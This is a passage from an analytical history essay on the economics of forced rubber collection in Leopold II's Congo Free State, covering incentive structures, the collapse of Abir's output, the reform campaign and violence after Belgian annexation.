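The mutineers achieved more than any village did. They destroyed the Nile expedition and stayed free for years, and some got land, though from the Germans. But none of the mutinies ended with the soldiers returning to duty on better terms. The state fought them with African troops from other regions, so it never depended on any one group of soldiers as completely as it depended on soldiers in general. It also learned to prevent mutinies by mixing men from different peoples in each unit and stationing them far from home, which made it harder for them to conspire with each other or side with local villagers.

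The state needed its soldiers' loyalty, and it could also reward them in ways that harmed villagers. Officers flogged their men and paid them little, but often let them take food and women from the villages. A mutiny did not necessarily help the villagers either, since the mutineers still needed food.

### Whom Leopold had to keep happy

*Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita 2007) argues that rulers treat people well when they need those people's support to stay in power. Leopold is a good test because he ruled two countries at once, under very different institutions. The argument distinguishes the selectorate, which is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, from the winning coalition, which is the part of the selectorate whose support he must keep.

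The size of the coalition determines the cheapest way to keep it loyal. Suppose a ruler has a million francs, and spending it on roads would be worth 5 francs to each inhabitant. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give each of them 10,000 francs, and they will not care much about roads. If he needs 500,000, he can give each of them only 2 francs, and they would rather have the roads. The roads would also benefit people outside the coalition, since everyone can use them.

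When a ruler needs only a few supporters and could draw them from a large pool, the selectorate, anyone who deserts him for a rival is unlikely to get a place in the rival's coalition. His supporters therefore stay loyal for less than he could afford to pay them, and he keeps the rest. *Dateline Congo*, Bueno de Mesquita's version for general readers, attributes the difference between good and bad rule to how many people a leader has to keep happy.

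In Belgium, Leopold had to work with a parliament and cabinet that depended on voters. He supported a large programme of public works in 1886 and an 1889 law that banned work for children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours a day. In the Congo he relied on himself and on men he paid to enforce his orders, and he spent almost nothing on the inhabitants and took what he could. Bueno de Mesquita thinks the Congo reveals the real Leopold because he could choose his own institutions there.

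A ruler can need people's labor without needing their support. Congolese villagers produced nearly all of Leopold's income from the colony, but he did not need their approval to rule it, and no rival could replace him by offering them better treatment. He had to satisfy the officers, agents and investors who kept rubber production going, and they benefited from the system that harmed the villagers.

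The comparison is weaker than the "nearly perfect" natural experiment Bueno de Mesquita calls it, because only the ruler stayed the same. Belgium was also richer than the Congo, and had newspapers, courts and a population that Leopold regarded as his own people. Its electorate was large only by the standards of the time. When his reign began, 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians (about 2.3 per cent) could vote, and they could vote out a government but not the king. Some of the evidence that Leopold was a reformer is also wrong. The article credits him with compulsory primary education, which Belgium introduced only in 1914, after his death.

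The size of the electorate doesn't fully explain the Belgian reforms either. In the spring of 1886, strikes and riots spread through the industrial towns of Wallonia, and troops shot strikers. Most of these workers had no vote, but the public works and the labor law came soon afterwards. In 1893 a general strike pushed parliament into giving the vote to all adult men, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes. Belgian workers won a place in the selectorate partly by stopping work together, which Congolese workers could not do. This is consistent with the theory, in which a ruler widens his coalition when he can't afford to buy off or defeat a revolt, because Leopold could usually afford to fight in the Congo.

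Bueno de Mesquita tests whether racism better explains the difference by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator from 1965 to 1997, who also depended on a small coalition. Mobutu stole on an enormous scale while the population stayed poor, and Amnesty International's reports suggest that torture was more common under him than in most of Africa. European racism cannot explain how he treated his own countrymen.

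Mobutu's record shows that a ruler can neglect and rob the Congo without being a European racist, but not that racism made no difference under Leopold. The article attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths to Mobutu and millions to Leopold, a large gap that still needs explaining. The two cases are also not independent, because Mobutu took over a country that Leopold and the Belgians had shaped. Mobutu relied largely on copper and foreign aid, while Leopold needed labor from thousands of villages. A theory about how many supporters a ruler needs can explain why neither man cared about public welfare, but not why Leopold sent armed guards into villages to force people to collect rubber.

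### What the concessions left behind

Lowes and Montero measured what became of the places where the companies had ruled. Because the borders simply followed the edges of river basins, villages just inside and just outside the line should have been much alike before 1892. If their descendants now differ sharply at that line, the concessions are a likely reason. The basic equation is:

*y* = *α* + *γI* + *f*(*d*) + controls

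Here *y* is an outcome such as years of schooling, and *I* is 1 for people inside a former concession and 0 for people outside. *f*(*d*) accounts for gradual changes with distance from the border, and the controls include age and sex. *γ* (gamma) is the sudden jump at the border that remains after accounting for these. The data come from national household surveys in 2007 and 2014. The table gives the jump for everyone within 100 km of the border and for a narrower band of about 40 to 65 km.

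| Outcome | Jump, within 100 km | Jump, narrower band | Average within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | −1.4 | −1.8 | 5.1 |
| Share who can read | −15 points | −19 points | 47% |
| Wealth group, from 1 (poorest) to 5 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Women's height for age, percentile | −9 | −11 | 26 |
| Children's height for age, percentile | −9 | −9 | 25 |

By another measure in the same surveys, people inside the old concessions are about 26 per cent less wealthy. These differences are large for companies that lasted fourteen years, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss of schooling within 100 km runs from about 0.2 to 2.6 years.

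The border seems to matter because of the companies, not the rivers. When Lowes and Montero repeated the comparison at the edges of other large Congolese river basins, most showed smaller gaps. They also found no sign that missions or the Belgian colonial government had favoured one side. *Web Appendix for Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero 2021) adds that people living near the Abir posts that produced the most rubber in late 1904 are poorer today, although this is only a correlation across 16 survey locations. The old concessions also have about 25 per cent fewer people per square kilometre. Deaths in the rubber years could explain this, but so could flight and later migration.

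One possible reason for these gaps, according to their survey in Gemena, is that villages inside the old concessions have fewer elected chiefs. The available records indicate that before 1892 almost all local headmen on both sides of the border inherited their positions, so the companies did not abolish elections. Villages outside apparently moved towards elections later, while many of those inside kept the ruling families that had served the companies or the colonial state. Lowes and Montero also found that roads were about equally dense on both sides under the Belgians but are now sparser inside the old concessions, which fits their view that chiefs there do less to maintain them.

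People from the concessions reported more trust in others, felt closer to them and were more likely to say that people should share their income. Lowes and Montero had expected less trust, as research on the slave trade had found elsewhere in Africa. The difference in trust is about 0.4 standard deviations, but it is statistically significant only in the 100 km comparison. The experiments gave mixed results. In one, a player decided how much to take of the money another player had earned, and people from the concessions took 5 to 7 percentage points more. Lowes and Montero read this as support for sharing, but it could also mean that people from the concessions were more willing to take. When people had money to give away, the two groups gave the same amount.

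Their explanation is that villagers who could not rely on their chiefs had to rely on each other. Men often had to look for rubber in groups, far from home, and men of the same age made pacts of friendship and mutual aid. These pacts could help a man find vines or feed his family, but they did not protect him against rifles.

The study gives stronger evidence about the damage the companies did than about why workers couldn't bargain. It compares areas under the two companies with nearby areas, where people also suffered under the state and other traders, so it probably understates the total harm. It can't separate the effect of the violence from the effect of obedient chiefs, because the same villages had both. Since it measured trust in 2015, it can't show whether villagers already trusted each other in 1900 or learned to because of what the companies did.

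## Why did those in charge use up their own workforce?

Workers who can't bargain may still be fairly safe if their deaths cost their employer money. On paper, the rubber companies stood to lose money from such deaths for decades. Abir's contract of 1892 ran until 1922 and Anversoise's until 1942, so a gatherer who died in 1895 could have gone on delivering rubber for many years. But nearly all the people who decided how hard the gatherers worked counted gains and losses over fewer years than the contracts allowed.

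| Who | What he gained from more rubber now | What he lost if gatherers died later | How long he expected to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold | Dividends, export duties and the profits of the crown domain | Income from the Congo in his old age | Until he died or Belgium took over |
| Shareholder | Up to 2,100 francs a year per Abir share | Dividends, if he still held the share | Until he sold |
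| Abir's director in the Congo | Success in a job that consisted of raising output and cutting costs | Output that a successor might have to answer for | As long as the company kept him |
| Post agent | A 2 per cent commission | A few francs a year per gatherer, more if his post missed its target | Three years, about two of them at one post |
| Sentry | His pay, and whatever he took from the village | Almost nothing | Often a year |

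### The owners

Roes (2011), in *Contested Institutions and the limits to State Power*, argues that Leopold's priorities were always in Belgium, so he was reluctant to tie up money in the Congo for long and wanted large returns quickly. He was 57 when he granted the two concessions. By one estimate, he made 70 million francs from the rubber system between 1896 and 1905. He spent much of the income on grand buildings and imperial schemes instead of on running the colony.

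Leopold also had a commercial reason to hurry. According to Hochschild, Leopold knew that the price of rubber would fall once the new plantations in Asia and Latin America matured. Rubber gathered after that would be worth less, even if the workers survived to gather it.

Abir's shareholders did extremely well for a few years. The company's output rose from 70 tons in 1895 to 410 tons in 1898. It made about 131,000 francs in profit in its first two years combined, and nearly 2.5 million in 1898 alone. That year it paid a dividend of 1,100 francs on shares that originally cost 500. In 1900, its best year, it paid 2,100 francs a share, or 4.2 million in all. By then the state owned half the shares, and dividends and taxes from Abir made up a tenth of the state's revenue.

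By 1899 Abir had written off its entire initial investment, so its founders had no capital left to lose. John Thomas North, the British speculator who put up much of the money, had already died, and his heirs had sold their stake. Later buyers had more reason to worry about the company's future. When Abir re-registered in the Congo in 1898 to avoid Belgian taxes and regulations, it valued each new share at 14,300 francs. A buyer at that price would have needed nearly seven years of dividends at the 1900 level to recover the money.

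The freedom to sell could make shareholders careless, because buyers in Antwerp could not see the villages or the forest. Had buyers known that a company was destroying its own business, they would not have paid a high price for it. When revolts spread in 1905, Abir publicly blamed the missionaries and did not admit that it was running out of vines.

### The men on the spot

The police commander at Basankusu, where Abir's director in the Congo worked, was supposed to represent the state, but the company paid him bonuses if he was effective. The agents' pay probably mattered most, though, because they set the quotas and ran the prisons.

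An agent earned 1,800 francs a year, sometimes 2,100 in his second year, plus 60 francs' worth of trade goods a month to buy food and a 2 per cent commission on his post's rubber. In 1903 the agent at Bongandanga, where Casement watched the rubber delivery, made 16,800 francs in commission, more than nine times the basic salary. Most posts produced much less rubber. If the company based commissions on the sale price, its 58 agents averaged about 2,300 francs each on the 951 tons it exported that year at 7 francs a kilogram, or 3,300 at 10 francs. At the higher price, an agent got 0.20 francs for each kilogram, almost as much as the man who gathered it.

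A gatherer's death cost the agent far less than it cost the company. The average gatherer brought in about 15 kg of rubber a year, worth around 120 francs in profit to Abir but only 3 francs in commission to the agent. An agent with a year left at his post therefore lost 3 francs when a man died, while the company lost 120 francs for each year the man would have kept working. Many agents could not even count on finishing their contracts, since Europeans in the Congo died at a high rate.

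One rule did give agents a larger stake in keeping gatherers alive. An agent whose post missed its target had to make up the company's lost profit out of his own pay, so at a struggling post a missing gatherer could cost him 120 francs. But the penalty depended only on current output, and an agent could make up a shortfall much faster by adding villages to his list or raising the survivors' quota than by protecting gatherers' lives. When quotas rose, survivors often had to send their wives and children into the forest too. The company hired agents on the understanding that they would increase production by half a ton to three tons a month.

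The directors could have given agents on short contracts a reason to keep villagers alive. Abir already kept lists of the men in each village, so it could have counted them at the beginning and end of an agent's term and paid him a bonus for each one still alive. Instead, it paid agents for rubber. The directors either did not think about what would happen to the villages over the next ten years or did not care.

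Officials in the state domain were in a similar position. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, describes constant pressure from Leopold for higher output and bonuses for the officials who delivered it. Staff turned over quickly, and an official's promotion could depend entirely on how much revenue he raised. Roes also warns against explaining these men's conduct by profit alone, since racism, fear and near-certain impunity shaped it as well. Still, the incentives all favoured higher output, so even an agent who felt no hatred had little reason to hold back.

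The sentries, many of whom left after a year, had the shortest horizon of anyone and no stake in how the village fared afterwards.

### Why a ruler might take less

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that even a completely selfish ruler may treat his subjects tolerably if he expects to stay. In his account, a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and keeps other bandits out does better by taking a regular share as tax, because people who keep part of what they produce have a reason to produce more, and he can tax them again next year.

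Suppose villagers produce goods worth 100 when the ruler takes half, but only 60 when he takes 80 per cent, because they have less reason to work. He collects more at the lower rate, 50 rather than 48. He may also pay for roads or courts if they increase his income by more than they cost.

The Congo met few of the conditions of Olson's argument about bandits who settle down, although Leopold looks like one. He had shut rival traders out of most of the country, and he held it for 23 years.

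A ruler has reason to show restraint only if he expects to benefit from it. Olson argued that a ruler who fears losing power soon will behave like a roving bandit, while a king with an heir has more reason to think ahead. Leopold's only son had died in 1869, and in 1889 the king made a will leaving the Congo to Belgium, so the Belgian state would inherit any forest or village he spared. Under the loan agreement of 1890, Belgium could also annex the Congo ten years later. It chose not to in 1901, but Leopold could not have counted on that during the 1890s, when the rubber system was spreading.

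A ruler's interest in future output protects his workers only if his collectors share that interest or he controls them. Leopold had such an interest, but his agents and sentries behaved like roving bandits, who take all they can because they don't expect to stay.

Finally, a ruler will stop taxing too heavily only if it hurts him soon enough. In Olson's account it does, because overtaxed people work less. The companies had largely removed this check by punishing anyone who brought in too little. Force kept the rubber coming for years while villagers neglected their fields, went hungry and cut their way through the forest. Leopold's income rose the whole time, so only someone deliberately looking ahead would have seen a reason to take less.

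### When harsh rule pays

An invented example shows how much depends on the time horizon. Suppose mild rule yields a profit of 1 a year for as long as it lasts. Harsh rule yields profit at a rate of 3 a year to begin with, but the workforce shrinks continuously at a rate of 15 per cent a year, and profit shrinks with it. Without interest, the total profit from *T* years of harsh rule is:

3 × (1 − *e*^(−0.15*T*)) / 0.15

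The constant *e* is about 2.718 and appears when something shrinks continuously at a fixed rate. The table compares the two kinds of rule over three periods: an agent's contract, the actual life of the two concessions, and the term of Abir's contract. The last two columns show what the profits are worth at the start if money earns 10 per cent a year.

| Years | Mild, no interest | Harsh, no interest | Mild, 10% interest | Harsh, 10% interest |
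|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 14 | 14.0 | 17.6 | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| 30 | 30.0 | 19.8 | 9.5 | 12.0 |

An agent who leaves after three years gets more than twice as much from harsh rule as from milder rule. If interest is ignored, an owner who stays for thirty years gets a third less from harsh rule, and the two methods yield the same total after almost nineteen years.

Interest changes the result for the owner because harsh rule brings in its profits early, and he can invest them elsewhere. If he stayed forever, mild rule would be worth 1/*r* to him and harsh rule 3/(0.15 + *r*), where *r* is the interest rate. The two are equal at 7.5 per cent. Above that rate, harsh rule makes him richer even if he never leaves.

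The risk of losing the business works like extra interest. If money earns 6 per cent and the owner sees a 5 per cent chance each year that Belgium will annex the colony, he should discount the future at about 11 per cent. Abir's founding terms gave ordinary shareholders a 6 per cent dividend before any division of the remaining profit, which suggests that they regarded about 6 per cent as a normal return. An investor who also feared annexation could easily have had a discount rate above the threshold in this example.

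A ratio of three to one probably exaggerates the profits from force compared with paid labour. On the earlier estimates, the companies kept 8.15 francs per kilogram by using force and would have kept 5.90 if they had paid volunteers 3 francs, a ratio of about 1.4 to one if both methods brought in the same amount of rubber. But a loss of 15 per cent a year is much too fast for deaths alone. Even a district that lost half of its people in fourteen years would have shrunk by only about 5 per cent a year, and this slower decline makes harsh rule look more profitable. With both corrections, total profits from harsh rule stay ahead for nearly fourteen years, ignoring interest. So an agent gained from harshness under any of these assumptions, while a company planning for thirty years gained only if it discounted the future heavily or if paying people properly would have cost a great deal.

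The slow rate at which workers were lost also matters by itself. If harsh rule really had earned three times as much per worker as milder rule, and the workforce had shrunk by 5 per cent a year, harsh rule would have earned about 47 units over thirty years to milder rule's 30, even without interest. An owner who plans for the long term can therefore still earn more while half of his workers die, if they die slowly enough and he takes enough from them in the meantime.

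### The vines as an investment

In 1973 the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a sole owner with a secure claim to a natural resource may make the most money by destroying it. His main example was whaling. Whales left in the sea breed, while the money from selling caught whales earns interest. If the whale population grows by at most 5 per cent a year and money earns 10 per cent, the owner makes more by killing the whales and investing the proceeds. But killing every last one pays only if the final few sell for more than they cost to catch, which isn't always true of animals scattered across an ocean.

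This fits the rubber vines better than it fits the gatherers. Nobody sold a gatherer, and a living one went on producing about 120 francs of profit a year. A carefully tapped vine could also go on producing, but anyone who cut it up got much of the rubber at once. New vines took a long time to replace it, and the *Clitandra* vine, which the state later told Abir to plant, gave no rubber for its first eight years. At 10 per cent interest, a franc received in eight years is worth about 0.47 francs today, and it is worth nothing to an agent who is leaving in two years.

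A gatherer's value to the company also depended on how long the vines lasted. Once the rubber was gone, Abir would have little use for the 47,000 men who knew how to find it. A director who expected the vines to last ten more years had no financial reason to worry about a gatherer's health after that, regardless of when the contract expired.

Copper mining in Katanga, in the southeast, gave employers more reason to plan for the long term. Leopold at first wanted the state to work the mines itself, and suggested adding some of the richest ones to his crown domain. His advisers had to explain that mines take years to become profitable and that he was unwilling to tie up his money for so long. The companies that eventually developed the mines had to raise capital in Europe, build railways and make regular debt payments, so they needed steady output. Roes finds that mine managers began to worry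 about desertion, accidents and disease among their workers, and some argued for recruiting married men with their families. Their concern was financial, since an expensive mine lost money every day it stood idle for lack of workers, and chiefs still forced men to go to the mines. Rubber posts required far less investment, because they consisted of some sheds, a house and a prison that villagers had built without pay.

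### Whoever cut first

Even a company that wanted to save its vines would have struggled to do so, because the people who cut them were competing with each other. A man in a hurry could kill a vine by cutting it down and chopping it up to squeeze out the latex, instead of tapping it through a small cut.

A gatherer might have spared a rubber vine if he could have counted on finding it there later. Suppose, for illustration, that a vine yields 1 kg now and another 1 kg next year if he taps it, but 1.5 kg now if he cuts it up. If *q* is the chance that someone else destroys the vine before he returns, tapping it yields an expected 1 + (1 − *q*) kg, which is more than 1.5 only if *q* is less than one half. With hundreds of other men searching the forest for the same vines under the same threat, *q* was probably not that low. A man who expected a flogging on delivery day would also give little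 weight to next year's kilogram.

Economists call this a shared-resource problem. Everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone leaves more for the others. The usual remedy is to give the resource to a single owner, who bears the whole loss if he ruins it. Abir was such an owner, since nobody else could legally take rubber from its concession. But it recreated the problem inside the company by dividing the forest among dozens of posts and paying each agent for what his post brought in.

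The company reached the edges of its territory in 1900 and spent the next three years filling the gaps between its posts. By 1903 it had 49 posts, with little empty forest between them. An agent who told his gatherers to spare the vines near a neighbouring post would have left them for his neighbour, and his successor would have earned the commission on any vines that survived his term.

Gatherers used up all the rubber vines up to 10 km from Basankusu within eighteen months of the post's opening. If vines were as common there as in the rest of the concession, about one to an acre, they used up as many as 78,000. By 1904 vines were running out as far as 50 miles from the posts, and villages fought each other over those that were left.

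Some officials tried to protect the rubber vines with the same methods they used to get the rubber. When people from Inongo cut down vines at Ibali, Jules Jacques, the commissioner of the Lake Leopold II district, threatened to kill them, even though he needed them to collect rubber. In a letter that Roes quotes, he told a subordinate to warn them that if they cut another vine, "I will exterminate them to the last man." Roes counts vine-cutting among the ways in which people resisted the state, so these villagers may have meant to end the rubber collection.

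### Who saw the damage

The people in charge knew that cutting could destroy the rubber vines. Abir banned destructive cutting in 1892, the year it was founded, and again in 1904. Neither ban had much effect, because the company kept demanding so much rubber that men could hardly collect it without destroying vines.

The state tried replanting. In 1896 it ordered Abir to plant 150 rubber trees or vines for every ton it exported, and in 1902 it raised the number to 500. By 1904 each post had about a hundred workers tending its plantation. The plantation at Bongandanga alone supposedly held more than a million plants in 1903, more than twice the 475,000 or so required for all the company's exports that year.

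The state's forestry officers found that some plantations were smaller than the rules required and that others existed only on paper. Abir also planted vines that looked like *Landolphia* but produced no rubber, so the state insisted on *Clitandra*, which its inspectors could recognise more easily. No evidence survives that any of these plantations produced rubber. Because the state counted plants, agents supplied plants to meet a count, much as soldiers had done with hands. An agent had to provide land and workers for plants that would benefit someone else years later, when those workers could have been collecting rubber that earned him a commission.

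Nobody set a comparable target for keeping people alive, although the damage to them was just as visible. Abir's posts recorded the deaths in their prisons. Missionaries had been reporting abuses almost since the company arrived, and in 1901 several Belgian newspapers published an account by one of its former agents. The state opened an investigation and heard testimony from missionaries at Bongandanga. Abir responded by refusing to carry the missionaries' mail on its steamers, stopping their boats, and forcing them to buy food from its stores instead of from villagers.

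Leopold had set up a channel for such warnings in 1896, when he appointed six missionaries to a Commission for the Protection of the Natives. It could inform the authorities of abuses but had no power to stop them. Hochschild notes that none of the six lived in the main rubber districts, that Leopold gave them no money for travel, and that they met only twice. This suggests that he wanted the commission mainly for show.

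Leopold made a more serious effort when he invited the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine, whose doctors studied the spread of sleeping sickness in the Congo from 1903 to 1905. One of their main recommendations was to keep infected people out of districts that were still healthy. This was sensible, but the rubber system could not work without constant travel. Doctors could also do little for patients who were hungry and exhausted, and Leopold had not asked them to advise him on the quota.

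Warnings of this kind reached Brussels, and the administration there could have reduced its demands. Roes found that the instructions following the forty-hour decree of November 1903 were meant to give existing practice a regular legal basis rather than change it. In January 1904 Hubert Droogmans, a senior official in Brussels, wrote to the governor-general in the Congo that revenue should continue to increase.

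## What brought the violence down?

Harms (1975), in *The end of red rubber*, argued that the system in Abir's territory broke down because the rubber ran out, and that the reforms had no effect there. Popular accounts usually credit the international campaign against Leopold instead. When Droogmans asked for more revenue in January 1904, Abir had just had its second most profitable year. Its output fell by about half that year, the company left its concession in 1906, and Leopold lost the whole colony in 1908.

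The violence did not end quickly. The dates support Harms's explanation for Abir. The campaign had more effect afterwards, when it took the colony away from Leopold and made officials answer for some of the killings.

### The campaign

Few people in Europe paid attention to the missionaries' reports until E. D. Morel took up the subject. Morel worked for a Liverpool shipping line that carried the Congo's trade. Around 1900 he noticed that the ships brought back rubber and ivory worth far more than the goods they took out, and that much of the outgoing cargo was guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the people who gathered the rubber, and left the firm to write about it.

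In May 1903 the House of Commons passed a resolution asking the British government to consult the other Berlin powers about conditions in the Congo. Casement travelled inland that summer, and the government published his report in early 1904. Morel founded the Congo Reform Association a few weeks later. Missionaries supplied it with testimony and photographs. Alice Seeley Harris took the best-known photograph at Baringa in May 1904. It shows a man named Nsala looking at the severed hand and foot of his five-year-old daughter, whom Abir's guards had killed the day before.

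The report by Leopold's own Commission of Inquiry did him more damage than Casement's, which he could dismiss as the work of a rival power's agent. In June 1906 he issued decrees that forbade companies to arm their African guards, let people pay their tax in money instead of rubber, and set rules for sending soldiers against a village.

By then the Belgian parliament was debating whether to take over the colony, and Leopold made Belgium pay for it. According to Hochschild, Belgium assumed 110 million francs of the Free State's debts, promised 45.5 million for the king's unfinished building projects, and granted him another 50 million as a mark of gratitude. Belgium took control in November 1908 under a new colonial charter that banned forced labor for private companies.

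### Abir runs out of rubber

The table sets Abir's output beside the campaign.

| Year | Abir's rubber | The campaign and the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1895 | 70 tons | Scattered missionary reports |
| 1898 | 410 tons | Scattered missionary reports |
| 1903 | 951 tons exported | Commons resolution; Casement's journey |
| 1904 | About half as much as in 1903 | Casement's report; Congo Reform Association founded; Commission of Inquiry arrives |
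| 1905 | Revolts; some posts collect little or nothing | The Commission reports |
| 1906 | Abir withdraws in September | Reform decrees; Belgian parliament debates annexation |
| 1908 | The state collects what little is left | Belgium annexes the colony |

Rubber output had collapsed before the Commission of Inquiry reached Abir's territory in December 1904. Reforms could hardly have caused the company to lose half its output, because it made none. In 1905 Leopold sent a high commissioner to check whether Abir was carrying out the Commission's recommendations, and the company told him it had no intention of doing so. The state also stationed two deputy prosecutors in the concession, but one investigated only missionaries and the other brought few cases against Abir's men.

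Harms attributes the collapse to how the company expanded. Each post stripped the forest around it and reached further out, until the stripped areas met and the company had no fresh forest left. Production figures for other concession companies suggest the same pattern. The entire Lulonga concession, just west of Abir, produced seven tons of rubber in 1905. Lulonga, Abir and Anversoise all returned their territories to the state in 1906.

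Revolt is the obvious alternative explanation. In 1905 people around Baringa speared several sentries and stopped supplying the post with food, and the post recorded no rubber for 1905–06. About half the population around Mompono fled. At Bongandanga the agent tried to prevent a revolt by collecting rubber every three weeks instead of every two. This is one of the few known cases in which the threat of resistance won villagers a lighter quota. It didn't last, because a revolt broke out anyway and someone burned down one of the company's outposts. The Commission may have encouraged these revolts, since many of its witnesses hoped their testimony would end the quota. If so, the campaign helped reduce Abir's output in a way Leopold had not planned.

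Later events favour Harms's account. Abir's new director, an American named Richard Mohun, admitted in March 1906 that the company had lost control and suggested that the state take over. In September 1906 the state agreed to collect the rubber and pay Abir 4.5 francs per kilogram until 1952. Leopold told the shareholders that exports would return to normal within two years. He sent 650 soldiers under twelve European officers, roughly what he would have done if disobedience were the whole problem. After four months they returned and reported that some areas were still in revolt and that almost no vines were left.

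The state then cut the quota to 6 kg per man a year, compared with the 104 kg Abir had originally demanded. Even if all 47,000 men on Abir's lists had delivered that much, the total would have been 282 tons, less than a third of the exports of 1903. Some men could not find even 6 kg. Eventually the authorities let villagers cut down the remaining vines and grind up the bark, and then abolished the rubber tax there. Abir lost little, because it collected its share of whatever the state exported and had almost no expenses.

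Rubber prices fell several years after Abir's rule ended, so they cannot explain its collapse. When the state took over, according to Harms, rubber sold for 13.5 francs a kilogram in Antwerp, well above the 10 francs of the boom in the late 1890s. The price peaked in 1910 and then fell by more than half by 1913, as Southeast Asian plantations came into full production. Harms dates the end of the African rubber boom to 1913. Asian rubber also ruined the plantations of German East Africa, whose trees gave a poorer latex. The fall in price ensured that nobody would revive forced rubber collection on the old scale.

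Harms's argument explains the fall in rubber output better than the fall in violence. As the vines disappeared, the company kept demanding much the same weight of rubber from a forest that could no longer supply it, and 1905, when rubber was scarce, was one of the bloodiest years on record for its sentries. Exhaustion of the vines stopped the violence of rubber collection only when there was no rubber left to collect. It also can't explain why Leopold gave up his colony, or why the government that replaced him did not force people to gather something else on the same terms, as officials had done at Lake Tumba.

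### The Aruwimi district after annexation

The change of government was slow to reach the villages of the Aruwimi, a northern forest district about twice the size of Belgium. *After Red Rubber*, by Van Oost and Henriet, covers the district from 1908 to 1914, using the district commissioner's monthly reports, officials' personnel files, and loose papers such as medical reports. Officials wrote most of these records, which are therefore better evidence of the violence that worried the administration than of the violence it took for granted.

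The Lomami Company had collected rubber in the district since 1898. In 1908 it employed 43 commercial agents, more than the state had officials in the whole Aruwimi, and it was losing money because the vines were running out. Its agents ignored the ban on arming African employees. Achille Suy, who ran the trading post at Likaka, constantly sent workers with Albini rifles into the villages, according to an August 1908 report, and kept twice as many bullets as the law allowed. The state took away his right to carry arms. Around the same time, a village guard complained that people from another post had carried off all the women, so his village could not deliver the cassava bread it owed the state.

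Both complaints date from the last months before annexation, so they are evidence of what Belgium inherited. But the fighting at Likaka continued after annexation. In September 1911 the district commissioner reported that villagers regularly met the company's agents with arrows and that the agents shot back. In 1912 an agent named Duvieusart told a villager, Ifulufulu, to keep things quiet while he slept. When Ifulufulu woke him by shouting at someone to take a crying child away, Duvieusart shot him in the wrist and chest.

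Van Oost and Henriet think rubber collection may even have become harsher in these years, because gatherers had to stay in the forest for weeks or months and live on leaves, berries and roots. But officials began to interfere. They stationed more staff in the concession, and in 1912 they arrested five company agents after British consuls complained. That year the district commissioner called the company "a true state within a state."

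More officials did not necessarily mean less killing. In April 1910 the district commissioner, Lund, went to a police post at Lokilo and personally led about a hundred soldiers against five nearby villages he considered rebellious. He ordered his officers to kill as many people as they could, and the soldiers killed 167 men, women and children. Another operation in the north of the district killed 258 people the same year. The two operations killed 425 people in one district in the second full year of Belgian rule.

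Lund told his officers to leave the details out of their reports. His superiors noticed the gaps and sent an inspector, who took statements from the soldiers. Under the decrees of 1906, Lund should have tried a show of force before he attacked. He told the minister in Brussels that there had been no other way. Lund's successor ordered officials to win people's trust instead of frightening them, but nobody prosecuted Lund or his officers after they returned to Europe.

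Joseph Dandoy, another official in the district, forced a girl of about twelve to live with him by threatening to arrest her father. On his next tour, the state put him in charge of its three posts in the Lomami concession, where witnesses accused him of abusing several soldiers' wives. A court acquitted him and the government lost its appeal, but it pushed him out in 1914 and recorded illness as the reason. According to Van Oost and Henriet, his superiors worried more about army discipline and relations with chiefs than about the women. The government had less reason to act for villagers, who could not mutiny as soldiers could.

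Van Oost and Henriet conclude that annexation mainly changed what officials had to justify, while conduct in the field changed more slowly. Official inquiries predated annexation, and one had followed the killings near Bolobo in 1900. Van Oost and Henriet decline to ask whether colonial rule "improved", because they regard racism and violence as part of any colonial project. Whether fewer people died is still worth asking, but a few cases from one district can't answer that.

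The Aruwimi files support the case for outside pressure in one respect. The government investigated Lund while British consuls were touring the colony and Belgian socialists and the Congo Reform Association were looking for scandals. The pressure therefore still had effects after 1908, though it also gave ministers a reason to keep the investigation's results quiet. Morel later wrote that the transfer to Belgium had brought "no change whatsoever", but his association dissolved in 1913, when it judged that enough had changed.

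### Money instead of rubber

The most important legal change was the end of the rubber quota. The 1906 decree had let people pay their tax in money, but little money circulated in the villages, so most kept paying in rubber or food. In March 1910 Belgium decided to give up the state's claim to forest products zone by zone, and from July 1912 nobody in the colony was supposed to owe rubber. In the Aruwimi, rubber collection fell from about 184 tons in 1907 to 13 tons in 1911, partly because the state was abolishing the tax and partly because the vines were gone.

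Van Oost and Henriet argue that Belgium ended the old system only after wild rubber had almost disappeared and could no longer compete on the world market. The first reason is plausible, but the second doesn't fit the date of the decision, March 1910, when the price of rubber was close to its all-time high. Belgium was giving up a claim that would still have been valuable wherever vines survived, which suggests that politics had some influence.

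The money tax still forced people to work, but a man who owed francs instead of rubber could sell palm nuts, carry loads or work for whichever employer treated him best. How much this helped him depended on where he lived. Near a river or a town he could earn the tax from his own farm, but employers knew that a man in a remote village might have to leave for months to find anyone who paid in cash.

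The government also made it harder to leave by requiring everyone to belong to a fixed chiefdom and to get an official's consent before moving out of it. In the Aruwimi, the state had 55 recognised chiefs in 1908 and 293 chiefs and sub-chiefs in 1912. These chiefs and sub-chiefs collected the tax and supplied men for public works. From 1917 the government also compelled villagers in many districts to grow cotton and other crops.

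### Scarcity and the copper mines

After the rubber years, employers competed for a smaller population. If needing workers is enough to make rulers careful, the shortage should have led employers to treat workers better, especially at the copper mines of Katanga, where they had more reason to plan ahead. The colonial state also had reason to plan ahead, because it held a large stake in Union Minière, which ran the mines, and was entitled to two thirds of the profits.

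*From coercion to compensation* (Juif and Frankema, 2016) traces how the company responded to the labor shortage. Population decline was not the only cause of the shortage, and nobody can say how much it contributed. Katanga had always been thinly populated, and farmers there could earn money by selling food to the mines instead of working in them. The rubber years also contributed because people who remembered them did not trust European employers.

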